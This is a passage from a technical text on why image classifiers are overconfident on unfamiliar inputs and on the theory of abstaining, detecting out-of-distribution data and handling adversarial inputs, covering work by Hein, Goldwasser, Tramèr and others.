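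## Why networks are confident on images unlike their training data

Networks often assign high confidence scores to unfamiliar images, like those in the worked example, partly because of what the usual score measures.

### What softmax measures

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a number called a logit, which is higher when the image has more of the features that count towards that class. Softmax converts the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

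p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the gaps between logits. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets logits of 9 for cat and 4 for dog, and a photograph of a bicycle gets −3 and −8. The bicycle has far less support for either label, but the gap is 5 in both cases, so both images get a confidence of 0.993.

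In a classifier with only the classes "cat" and "dog", the softmax value for "cat" is best read as the probability that an image shows a cat, given that it shows either a cat or a dog. It doesn't account for how similar the image is to the training data. The value depends on the gap between the two classes' logits, which is zero on the decision boundary and tends to grow with distance from it. An image of a bicycle can lie far from the boundary, as a typical cat image does, and so be classified as a cat or a dog with high confidence.

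Researchers had noticed the problem by 2015, when *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* described deep networks as designed for closed-set recognition, in which every test image belongs to a known class. Rejecting images whose softmax value fell below a threshold helped only somewhat with unknown objects.

### The theorem about ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that, for a very common type of network, confidence tends to 1 as the input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. The theorem covers networks built from the usual layers with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

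1. As long as no unit switches between passing its input on and outputting zero, each logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, with one such function per logit in each.
2. Multiplying an input x by a growing number t traces a ray outwards from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
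3. In that last region, the logit of class k is t·s_k + a_k, where the slope s_k and the constant a_k don't depend on t. The class with the largest slope eventually leads, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to t.
4. The top probability is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−lead)), summed over the other classes. As the leads grow without limit, it tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear part within any region. If two did, the difference between their scores would stay constant however far the input moved along a ray in that region, and they could share the probability. Classes with different linear parts can still have equal slopes along particular rays, but these rays make up a negligible share of all directions, which is why the theorem includes the words "almost any". Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally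 trained network that breaks it.

Suppose a network has two classes and the larger logit exceeds the other by 0.5t. The confidence is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.5t)), which is 0.62 at t = 1, 0.99 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 20. A rejector with a threshold of 0.9 accepts every input on this ray beyond t = 4.4, and one with a threshold of 0.999 accepts every input beyond t = 13.8. No threshold below 1 rejects the distant inputs. Rescaling the logits doesn't help either, because halving them doubles these two distances but doesn't change the ranking of inputs by confidence.

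The theorem does not apply to some other designs. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular training points, gives every class a probability close to 1/K far from the data, so softmax alone does not cause the high confidence. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) add that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, keeps the logits bounded. Most vision transformers use layer normalisation. The gap between logits can still be large, though, and a gap of 7 is enough for a confidence of 0.999.

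### What the theorem leaves unexplained

Pixel values have a fixed range, usually written as 0 to 1, so images can't be scaled without limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to them. They still tested the construction by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on three sets of colour images. When they forced the scaled pixels back into the valid range, confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images. These images are very artificial, though, and ordinary photographs of things the network wasn't trained to recognise are a more practical concern.

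They also measured this for a network trained on CIFAR-10, using a threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Their results are in the table.

| Images | Average confidence | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny images of 100 other classes) | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 75.7% | 69.8% |
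| Blurred noise | 82.5% | 81.8% |

Average confidence is lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but the two ranges overlap so much that most unfamiliar images still pass the threshold. When Hein and colleagues adjusted the noise to raise confidence, average confidence reached 100%.

The network trained on digits had an average confidence of 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing, 49% on greyscale photographs and 46% on noise. Distance from the training data explains these numbers poorly, because confidence was highest on the images most like digits, whereas the theorem is about inputs extremely unlike the training data.

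### Features that unfamiliar images share with familiar ones

A more plausible cause of the network's confidence on real images is that they contain features it already uses. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training doesn't push a network to learn anything beyond what helps separate its own classes. A classifier of cats and dogs may then confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes the two.

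They demonstrated this by training ResNet-18 on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, where it reached 95% accuracy. When they then showed it dogs, the dogs' features (the outputs of the layer just before the logits) overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. A detector based on distance from the training classes in this feature space had an AUROC of 53.7%, meaning that it ranked an image from the training classes as more familiar than a dog 53.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The differences between cats and dogs that are obvious to a person were of no use to the network for telling cats from trucks.

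*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) builds on the "familiarity hypothesis", which holds that detectors respond only to the absence of familiar features and not to new ones. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that small weights learned in training suppress features that don't separate the known classes, including information that could reveal an unknown class. Its detector combines the features from before and after this weighting, and both were essential to its performance.

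Researchers agree less about neural collapse, a pattern late in training in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point and the K class averages form a regular figure in K − 1 dimensions. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the resulting compression causes blindness to simple geometric structures, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports an especially severe loss of dimensions in networks trained on a single kind of image. *BootOOD* (2025) treats the same geometry as an advantage, because tight clusters leave space around them, but it also trains the network to push synthetic outliers into that space. The two views may therefore be compatible, since collapse could help when training keeps unfamiliar images out of the clusters and hurt otherwise.

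### Training for low confidence on noise and outliers

If training never rewards low confidence on unfamiliar images, an obvious fix is to add images for which it does. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to give every class equal probability on them. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible.

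The stronger version cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and on house numbers from 80% to 26%. The error rate on CIFAR-10 didn't rise. But confidence on CIFAR-100 images stayed at 76.4%, and on classrooms it rose slightly. The network evidently learned nothing from noise about photographs similar to its training images. The theorem also still applied, since scaling up the noise brought confidence back to 99.9%, though this took a median factor of 45 instead of 8.

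Outlier exposure replaces the noise with a large collection of real images from other sources. It detects more, but it makes answers less accurate under some kinds of shift. When Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, the network got better at detecting most kinds of new object, though not MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers used. But its accuracy fell by more than 10% on known objects in altered conditions, which a selective classifier could have answered correctly.

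### An added "none of these" class

The network can instead have an extra class for everything else, trained on the same sort of outliers. An ordinary extra class doesn't escape the theorem, because its logit is also linear far from the data and may have a smaller slope than some known class. Rashid and colleagues give it a logit that grows faster:

z_none = w · G(x)² + b

Here G(x) is the vector of squared features, and every weight in w is positive. The other logits are linear in the features, so if the features keep growing, the squared term eventually exceeds those logits.

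Suppose the two known classes in the earlier example have logits 0.25t and −0.25t, which keeps the lead at 0.5t, and the extra class has logit 0.01t² − 3. Confidence in the leading known class is 0.98 at both t = 10 and t = 20. The extra class has the largest logit by t = 34, and at t = 40 confidence in the known class is down to 0.05. The proof guarantees that the extra class eventually overtakes the known class but doesn't establish how soon, and an unfamiliar photograph might correspond to t = 15, where confidence in the known class is still high.

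Rashid and colleagues set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, then measured how many unfamiliar inputs also pass. The far-away inputs are noise multiplied by 10,000. The other columns show averages over six ordinary test sets, two of which are noise within the valid pixel range.

| Method | CIFAR-10, far-away | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-100, far-away | CIFAR-100, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
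| Standard training | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 25.9% |
| Density model of the features, no outliers | 0% | 38.0% | 0% | 66.0% |

The squared features completely solve the far-away problem but make hardly any difference on ordinary images, where the improvement over standard training comes from the outliers. The density model also rejects every far-away input but accepts most of the unfamiliar images in the CIFAR-100 test. So the weakness described in the theorem and the mistakes on real photographs are largely separate problems.

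How well an extra class works also depends heavily on which outliers the network was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Bayesian last layers

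A standard network uses one fixed value for each weight. A Bayesian network uses a probability distribution over weights and averages the predictions, so that disagreement among plausible weights lowers the confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved for two classes that doing this in the last layer alone normally keeps far-away confidence below a limit smaller than 1. If the logit gap has mean m and variance v, the confidence is approximately

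1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

Far from the data, both the mean and the standard deviation of the gap grow in proportion to t, so their ratio approaches a constant. If both are 0.5t in the running example, confidence rises from 0.62 at t = 1 to 0.82 at t = 10 and levels off near 0.83. Under this approximation, the method doesn't change the predicted labels. But a rejector with a threshold of 0.8 would still answer on every input far enough along this ray.

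In tests with ten classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, the method cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. The MNIST network's confidence fell only from 100% to 99.9%, although a method that treats all the layers as uncertain, and needs more computation, lowered it to 55.6%. The gains were small on ordinary images, where the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC rose from 95.8% to 96.4% against house numbers and from 91.9% to 92.7% against classroom scenes. Assuming more uncertainty about the weights further lowers confidence on inputs far from the training data, but it also lowers confidence on familiar images.

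In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) removed the remaining confidence by adding a term whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The ratio then tends to zero, and the confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K.

Li and colleagues object that this kind of uncertainty is about the network's weights, so it shrinks with more training data even when a new object remains just as unfamiliar. They fitted a Bayesian last layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added familiar training images, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar ones, and its performance approached that of the ordinary network.

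### When detection can be learned at all

All these methods assume something about what unfamiliar images look like. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether a method could work without such an assumption. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar data, works for every allowed pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, meaning that its performance approaches that of the best available rule as the training data grows. The rule must accept familiar inputs as well as reject unfamiliar ones, so always abstaining doesn't count.

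Detecting unfamiliar images isn't learnable if every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources is allowed, because some pairs overlap and the same image could come from either source. Accepting that image is a mistake if it came from the unfamiliar source, and rejecting it is a mistake if it came from the familiar one. The better choice depends on how common unfamiliar images are in deployment, and the training data contains no information about that.

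Ruling out overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images doesn't guarantee that a detector can be learned, because a finite training set doesn't determine whether the images between its examples are familiar. For neural networks, including those that threshold the largest softmax probability, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable by a large enough network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each. That allows about 10^7398 different images, so the result offers little reassurance in practice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the analysis to AUC, the measure used in the AUROC figures above, and again concludes that there may be no algorithm that works in all scenarios.

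Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may depend on the distribution. Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is still not learnable in general, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It becomes learnable if a gap of known size τ separates the two kinds of input. Their procedure accepts an input only if no allowed unfamiliar distribution could have produced it, given the training data. With a known gap, it accepts any input within τ of a training example. They also get positive results without a gap if one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density.

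These positive results can require enormous amounts of data. If familiar inputs filled a cube of side 1 in only ten dimensions, and τ were 0.1 in each coordinate, covering the cube would take about 5^10, or 10 million, well-placed examples. Photographs occupy a much smaller part of pixel space than that suggests, and Garov and Chaudhuri think practical detectors may succeed because real data has such convenient properties. A gap is believable between digits and landscapes, but much less so between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have similar styles and subjects. Fang and colleagues leave open whether detection is feasible in such cases.

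### Uncertainty about the label and unfamiliarity with the image

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that commonly used detectors don't measure the probability that an image comes from a different source than the training data. A softmax threshold measures how unsure the network is about which known label applies, and a feature-based detector measures how unusual the image's features are.

Networks can be uncertain about the labels of familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and networks are much less confident on these. Detectors based on logits could barely distinguish them from images of unknown classes, with an AUROC of around 0.6. Networks can also be confident about the labels of unfamiliar images. For 14 networks trained on ImageNet, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

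A selective classifier clearly fails when it is confident on an unfamiliar image, but low confidence on a familiar one can be appropriate. If a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, the network may well choose the wrong label, so abstaining is sensible. Ambiguity and unfamiliarity are both reasons to abstain, but detecting them requires different information, and a single softmax score mainly reflects ambiguity.

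To test how well the features separate familiar from unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both kinds, which no real detector could do before deployment. The classifier still made mistakes on difficult sets, and its AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect even with DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might reduce it using the same features. Keeping only the most useful feature dimensions improved a distance-based detector by more than 10 points on average, but the dimensions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection of others worse.

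Modelling the familiar images directly doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar data follows the same curve centred on 2. The values −1.5 and 1.5 are equally common among familiar data. If both sources are equally frequent, however, 1.5 has a 73% chance of being unfamiliar, while −1.5 has a 0.7% chance. A perfect model of the familiar data would give both values the same score, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of where the unfamiliar data lies.

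## What can be proved about abstaining on hostile or arbitrary inputs

The detection theorems in the last section concern rules learned from familiar images alone. A learner can have a much stronger guarantee if it sees a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding where to abstain, and may abstain on any share of them. The guarantee then covers every test distribution, including one that an attacker picks.

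### Few errors on any test distribution

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved this guarantee for classifiers with two labels. The learner receives n labelled inputs from a training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q, which can be anything. It outputs a classifier and a rule for abstaining. The theorem bounds two quantities:

- the error rate on Q, which is the share of test inputs that the system answers wrongly
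- the rejection rate on P, which is the share of inputs from the original distribution on which the system abstains

This is called PQ learning. The second bound limits rejections on P because no algorithm can guarantee few rejections on Q. For example, if a system was trained on lung scans taken before 2019 and Q consists of scans showing COVID-19, it may be right to reject nearly all of them. The rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, so it stays low when the two distributions are similar.

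The theorem assumes that the correct labels follow some rule in a class of classifiers fixed in advance, and that this rule is the same in training and in use. The class must also have a limited VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane into two sides, d is 3, because lines can split some sets of three points in all eight ways but no set of four points in all sixteen. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on Q is at most 2ε and the rejection rate on P is at most ε, where

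ε = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n

With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million inputs of each kind, ε is 3.4%. The system then answers at most 6.8% of test inputs wrongly and rejects at most 3.4% of original ones. The 6.8% is a share of all test inputs, so it must again be divided by coverage to get selective risk. If P and Q are 0.1 apart, coverage on Q is at least 86.6% and selective risk is at most 7.9%. If Q is entirely new, the system can satisfy the guarantee by rejecting every input.

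Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method when the training data underrepresent some groups of people, because most of the rejected inputs can then come from those groups. They recommend collecting more diverse data instead.

### How the algorithm decides what to reject

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train a classifier h that makes no mistakes on the labelled training inputs.
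2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If the search finds one, reject every input on which the two disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so with ε at 3.4% there are at most 29 rounds.

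The error rate is low because the true labelling rule belongs to the class and agrees with h on the training inputs. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted test inputs, the true rule would qualify in step 2, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The factor of two in the bound allows for chance differences between the batch and future inputs from Q.

The algorithm rarely rejects inputs drawn from P because it never rejects a training input, and the region it does reject is simple, built from at most 1/ε classifiers of limited complexity. If a region this simple contains none of a million random draws from P, it probably contains very little of P.

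The unlabelled batch is essential. Almost every classifier makes some mistakes, and an attacker who finds a misclassified image can submit it repeatedly. Each copy may look ordinary on its own, in which case a threshold fixed in advance accepts them all. In a batch, the copies form a dense cluster, which step 2 can reject if another classifier in the class fits the training data equally well but labels the cluster differently.

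The guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and who can replace any number of test inputs. The learner chooses what to reject only after the attacker has finalized the test batch, whereas an ordinary selective classifier sets its threshold before the attack begins.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained on eight lower-case letters, found examples that the classifier got wrong, and added thousands of near-copies to the test set, each with one pixel slightly changed. They compared it with SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain without access to the test inputs. SelectiveNet abstained about equally often on the ordinary letters (21%) and the adversarial set (24%), but its error rate rose from 0.02% to 76.8%. The simplified method trained a second classifier to distinguish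 the training batch from the test batch, and rejected inputs that clearly came from the test batch. It had a low error rate on the adversarial set and rejected few ordinary letters. But thousands of near-copies are easy to detect in a batch, so a more careful attack would be a harder test. Under a natural shift to a mixture of lower-case and capital letters, SelectiveNet's error rate was only 0.8%, so access to the test batch wasn't necessary there.

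### What the guarantee costs

Without distribution shift, the error rate of ordinary learning falls roughly in proportion to d/n. In PQ learning, the sum of the two rates can fall as fast as √(d/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as much data instead of twice as much.

The possible guarantees weaken further if no rule in the class is exactly right. Suppose the best rule has an error rate of η on both distributions. In some such cases, no learner can get both the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1% and 7.9% for η = 5%.

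*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest known upper bound for this case. If the user allows a rejection rate ρ on P, the error rate on Q is at most the best rule's test error, plus 1/ρ times the sum of two training errors, plus a small term that shrinks with more data. The two training errors are those of the rule with the lowest combined error on both distributions and the rule with the lowest training error. If all three errors are 1% and ρ is 10%, the bound is 1% + 2%/0.1 = 21%. Raising ρ to 20% lowers the bound to 11%.

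Putting a price on abstentions avoids part of this cost. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's setting, in which each abstention costs a fixed amount c and each error costs 1. Their algorithm considers every classifier in the class that fits the training labels, and chooses the abstentions that minimise the largest loss any of them could imply on the test batch. The expected loss per test input is at most

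c · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log₂(3n)/n

With c = 0.1, a distance of 0.1 and the same d and n as before, this bound is 1.04%. Each error counts as a loss of 1, so the expected share of test inputs answered wrongly is also at most 1.04%, compared with 6.8% in the PQ bound. The improvement is possible because the algorithm doesn't have to separately keep rejections on P low. However, this bound applies to the average over possible data sets, whereas the PQ bound holds with high probability.

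### How long the computation takes

Rejectron must repeatedly find the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on a given set of labelled data. This is NP-hard even for very simple classes, so no fast method is known and most experts expect none to exist.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, reduced the requirement for PQ learning to "reliable" learning, which means finding a classifier that almost never makes one particular kind of error. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains a classifier and divides the inputs by predicted label. Within each part, it trains further classifiers to flag test inputs but almost no training inputs, and it rejects whatever they flag. They also proved that a PQ learner can be used for reliable learning, so the two are equally hard up to a polynomial factor.

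Reliable learning appears hard even for conjunctions, which are rules such as "has whiskers and has fur and doesn't have hooves". A fast PQ learner for conjunctions would give a fast ordinary learner for DNF formulas, which combine several conjunctions with "or". Finding such a DNF learner is a long-standing open problem.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, if nothing is known about the training distribution, rejecting the whole test set when it looks different is no easier than judging each input. They start from a learner that either accepts the whole test set, with a guarantee of few errors, or rejects it. If it accepts, the system can answer every input. If it rejects, it has detected some difference between the training and test inputs, which their method amplifies by splitting the input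 space into regions until each region is either accepted or contains almost exclusively training inputs or almost exclusively test inputs. The system then abstains in the regions made up almost entirely of test inputs.

Rejecting whole test sets is therefore also hard for halfspaces, classifiers that divide the input space with a single flat boundary. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. This makes PQ learning of halfspaces fast for any pair of training and test distributions.

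The other way around the difficulty is to assume a convenient training distribution. For training inputs that follow a standard normal distribution, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first PQ learners for general halfspaces whose running time scales well with the number of dimensions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended such results to much richer classes. Within each predicted label, their procedure searches for simple polynomials of the input features that take much larger values on test inputs than on training inputs. It rejects the inputs with the most extreme values and repeats. For DNF formulas with s terms over d yes-or-no features, the running time is about d^(log² s), compared with about d^√s for the best earlier method. This result requires every combination of features to be equally common in training, which is far from true of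 any collection of photographs.

### Hostile inputs in a stream

Many systems must decide on each input as it arrives. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a stream of T inputs, each either drawn at random from a fixed distribution or injected by an adversary. The learner doesn't know which. It predicts or abstains on each input, then sees the correct label. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was a random draw.

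The table gives the best known guarantees on the total number of errors, with rough values for a million rounds. These values omit constants and, in the last three rows, logarithms.

| What the learner knows and faces | Total errors grow as | For T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Known distribution, VC dimension d | d² log T | 14d² |
| Unknown distribution, VC dimension 1 | √T | 1,000 |
| Unknown distribution, halfspaces in the plane | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
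| Unknown distribution, any finite VC dimension, injections fixed in advance | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |

Edelman and Goel proved that no algorithm can close the large gap between the first two rows without knowing the distribution. Even for VC dimension 1, every learner without that knowledge must make at least on the order of √T errors in the worst case.

The proof uses a tree whose nodes are the inputs, and only the nodes on one hidden path from the root are labelled positive. Time is divided into about √T blocks of √T rounds. In each block, the inputs are drawn at random from the roughly √T children of one node on the path, and only one of these children is also on the path. One block, chosen at random, contains the genuine inputs, and the adversary injects the inputs in all the others. If the learner abstains, the chance that the round was genuine is about 1/√T. If it predicts "negative", the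 chance that it is wrong is also about 1/√T. Either way, the expected loss is about 1/√T per round, which adds up to about √T over T rounds. Nothing the learner finds out in one block helps in the next. A learner that knew the distribution would recognise the genuine block and abstain in all the others without penalty.

The last row of the table comes from *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026). Their algorithm has a setting a, between 0 and 1/3, and makes on the order of T^(3a) wrong predictions and T^(1−a) mistaken abstentions. With a = 1/4, both are T^(3/4). They also prove that for some classes with VC dimension 1 and any a between 0 and 1, an adversary can force every learner to make either T^a/32 wrong predictions or T^(1−a)/2 mistaken abstentions. For a million rounds and a = 1/2, that is about 31 wrong predictions or 500 mistaken abstentions.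 Learners therefore do worse when they don't know the distribution, but the algorithm's error rate per round still tends to zero, even if the adversary injects half the stream.

It isn't yet known whether this holds for every class of finite VC dimension when the adversary reacts to the learner's behaviour. Yu and Blanchard prove it for some structured classes, including linear classifiers in any number of dimensions. They also show that the learner needs labels only for the inputs it answers. The clinic described earlier, by contrast, has labels only for rejected scans.

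### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

The results above allow inputs of any kind. Most research on adversarial inputs considers only small changes to a real image, with a limit r on the distance between the original and altered images. This distance may be, for example, the largest change to any pixel value or the straight-line distance between the two images as lists of pixel values.

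Detecting such an alteration and abstaining looks easier than labelling the altered image correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is at most a factor of two in r, if computing time is ignored. Call a detector robust on an image at distance r if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within r, either gives the correct label or abstains. Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never abstains:

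1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it abstains, search all images within r/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and output the label it gives there. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker changes an image x into an image z at most r/2 away. If the detector accepts z, its label is correct, because z is within r of x. If it abstains on z, the search in step 2 will still find an accepted image, because x itself is within r/2 of z. The search may find a different image w first, but w and x are both within r/2 of z, so w is within r of x and the detector's label for w is also correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at r/2 on every image where the detector was robust at r.

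The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many. The classifier is useless in practice because it has too many images to search. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 4 of its 255 steps in either direction, there are about 10^2931 images to check.

A similar construction works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at r/2, a detector can abstain whenever some image within r/2 of the input gets a different label, which makes it robust at r. The detector may be less accurate on unaltered images because it also abstains on those close to a decision boundary.

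### What 14 published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors, comparing each detector's accuracy at r with that of the best robust classifier known at r/2. For most detectors, the accuracy at r had to be estimated by subtracting the rates of false alarms on ordinary images, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors from 100%. This estimate is cautious because one image can count towards more than one rate. The table shows six of the comparisons.

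| Data | Allowed change r | Detector's implied accuracy at r | Best classifier's accuracy at r/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 per pixel value | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 per pixel value | 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 in straight-line distance | 75% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel value | 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 per pixel value | 30% | 55% |

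For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier more robust than any then known, often by a wide margin. The exceptions are in the last two rows. One detector for handwritten digits was reported to work against changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, which is enough to let an attacker replace one digit with another.

The comparison doesn't prove that any of the 12 results was wrong, because the implied classifiers are extremely slow, and unlimited computing time might make robust classification easy. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely because the main limit seems to be a lack of data. Existing methods already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but fail on new ones, and the construction uses no extra training data. A simpler explanation for the 12 results is that most of the detectors had been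 tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Researchers later broke many of these detectors with stronger attacks.

Results for certified defences, whose reported accuracy is proved, closely match the theorem. The best certified classifier at 4/255 was 39% accurate, and a certified detector at 8/255 was 37% accurate. At twice those distances, the accuracies were 33% and 32% respectively.

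### Abstaining more on ordinary images

Tramèr's definition counts abstaining on an unaltered image as a failure. A selective classifier that abstains on 20% of unaltered images can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 80%, and the theorem implies little about systems that abstain on many such images to be safer.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that enlarging the region in which a fixed two-class classifier abstains involves an unavoidable trade-off. A larger region always reduces the share of altered inputs that the classifier answers wrongly, but always increases the share of unaltered inputs that it gets wrong or abstains on.

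Only the inputs in the added region matter to the proof. Suppose 5% of all unaltered inputs fall in this region and the classifier would have labelled them correctly, while 12% of all altered inputs fall in it and the classifier would have labelled them wrongly. The ordinary error then rises by 5 percentage points and the adversarial error falls by 12.

This result is quite limited because it compares only regions where one contains the other. A better confidence score or a better classifier could reduce both errors at once. The result also assumes that the altered inputs are the same for both regions. An attacker who learns where the system now abstains can aim for wrong answers elsewhere, so some of the 12 points may come back.

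### Conformal sets that allow for alterations

The rank argument for conformal sets fails under attack because an altered image's score is no longer comparable to the calibration scores. But if the alteration is at most r, the system can allow for the worst case. An ordinary set contains every label whose score, one minus its softmax value, is at most the cutoff q. A robust set contains every label whose score is at most q for some image within r of the one received. The unaltered image is one such image, so the robust set contains every label in the unaltered image's ordinary set. It therefore still contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

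Calculating the lowest possible score exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers bound it instead. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) build networks with a known limit on how fast their outputs can change with the input. If the score can change by at most L per unit of distance, its lowest value within distance r of the input is at least the observed score minus L·r.

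Suppose q is 0.7 and L·r is 0.1. An ordinary set then contains every label with a softmax value of at least 0.3, and a robust set contains every label with at least 0.2. If a photograph gets 0.75 for cat and 0.25 for dog, the ordinary set contains only "cat", so the system answers. The robust set contains both labels, so the system abstains, even if nobody has altered the image.

The other approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the image before the network sees it. Two images that are close together produce largely overlapping clouds of noisy versions, so the probability of any outcome can't differ much between them. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, an outcome with probability β on the original has a probability of at least

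Φ( Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ )

on the altered image, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and r is the straight-line distance. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, apply this bound directly to the event that the set contains the true label. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, sets calibrated for a 90% containment rate still have at least 78.3% under attack. To guarantee 90% under attack, the user must calibrate for 96.3%, or for 98.9% if r is 0.5.

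The method runs the network once per image. Earlier smoothing methods estimated each score from many noisy copies of the image, and the best of them needed roughly 64 to 128 copies on ImageNet to produce sets of a similar size. With a large model, 5,000 images took under three minutes instead of almost six hours. However, the sets vary more from run to run, and the guarantee holds only on average over the noise, so an attacker who knows the noise in advance can defeat it.

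Zargarbashi and colleagues also report smaller sets than the Lipschitz method on CIFAR-10 at small distances. They used a vision transformer with an ordinary accuracy of 97.9%, so part of the advantage may come from the network.

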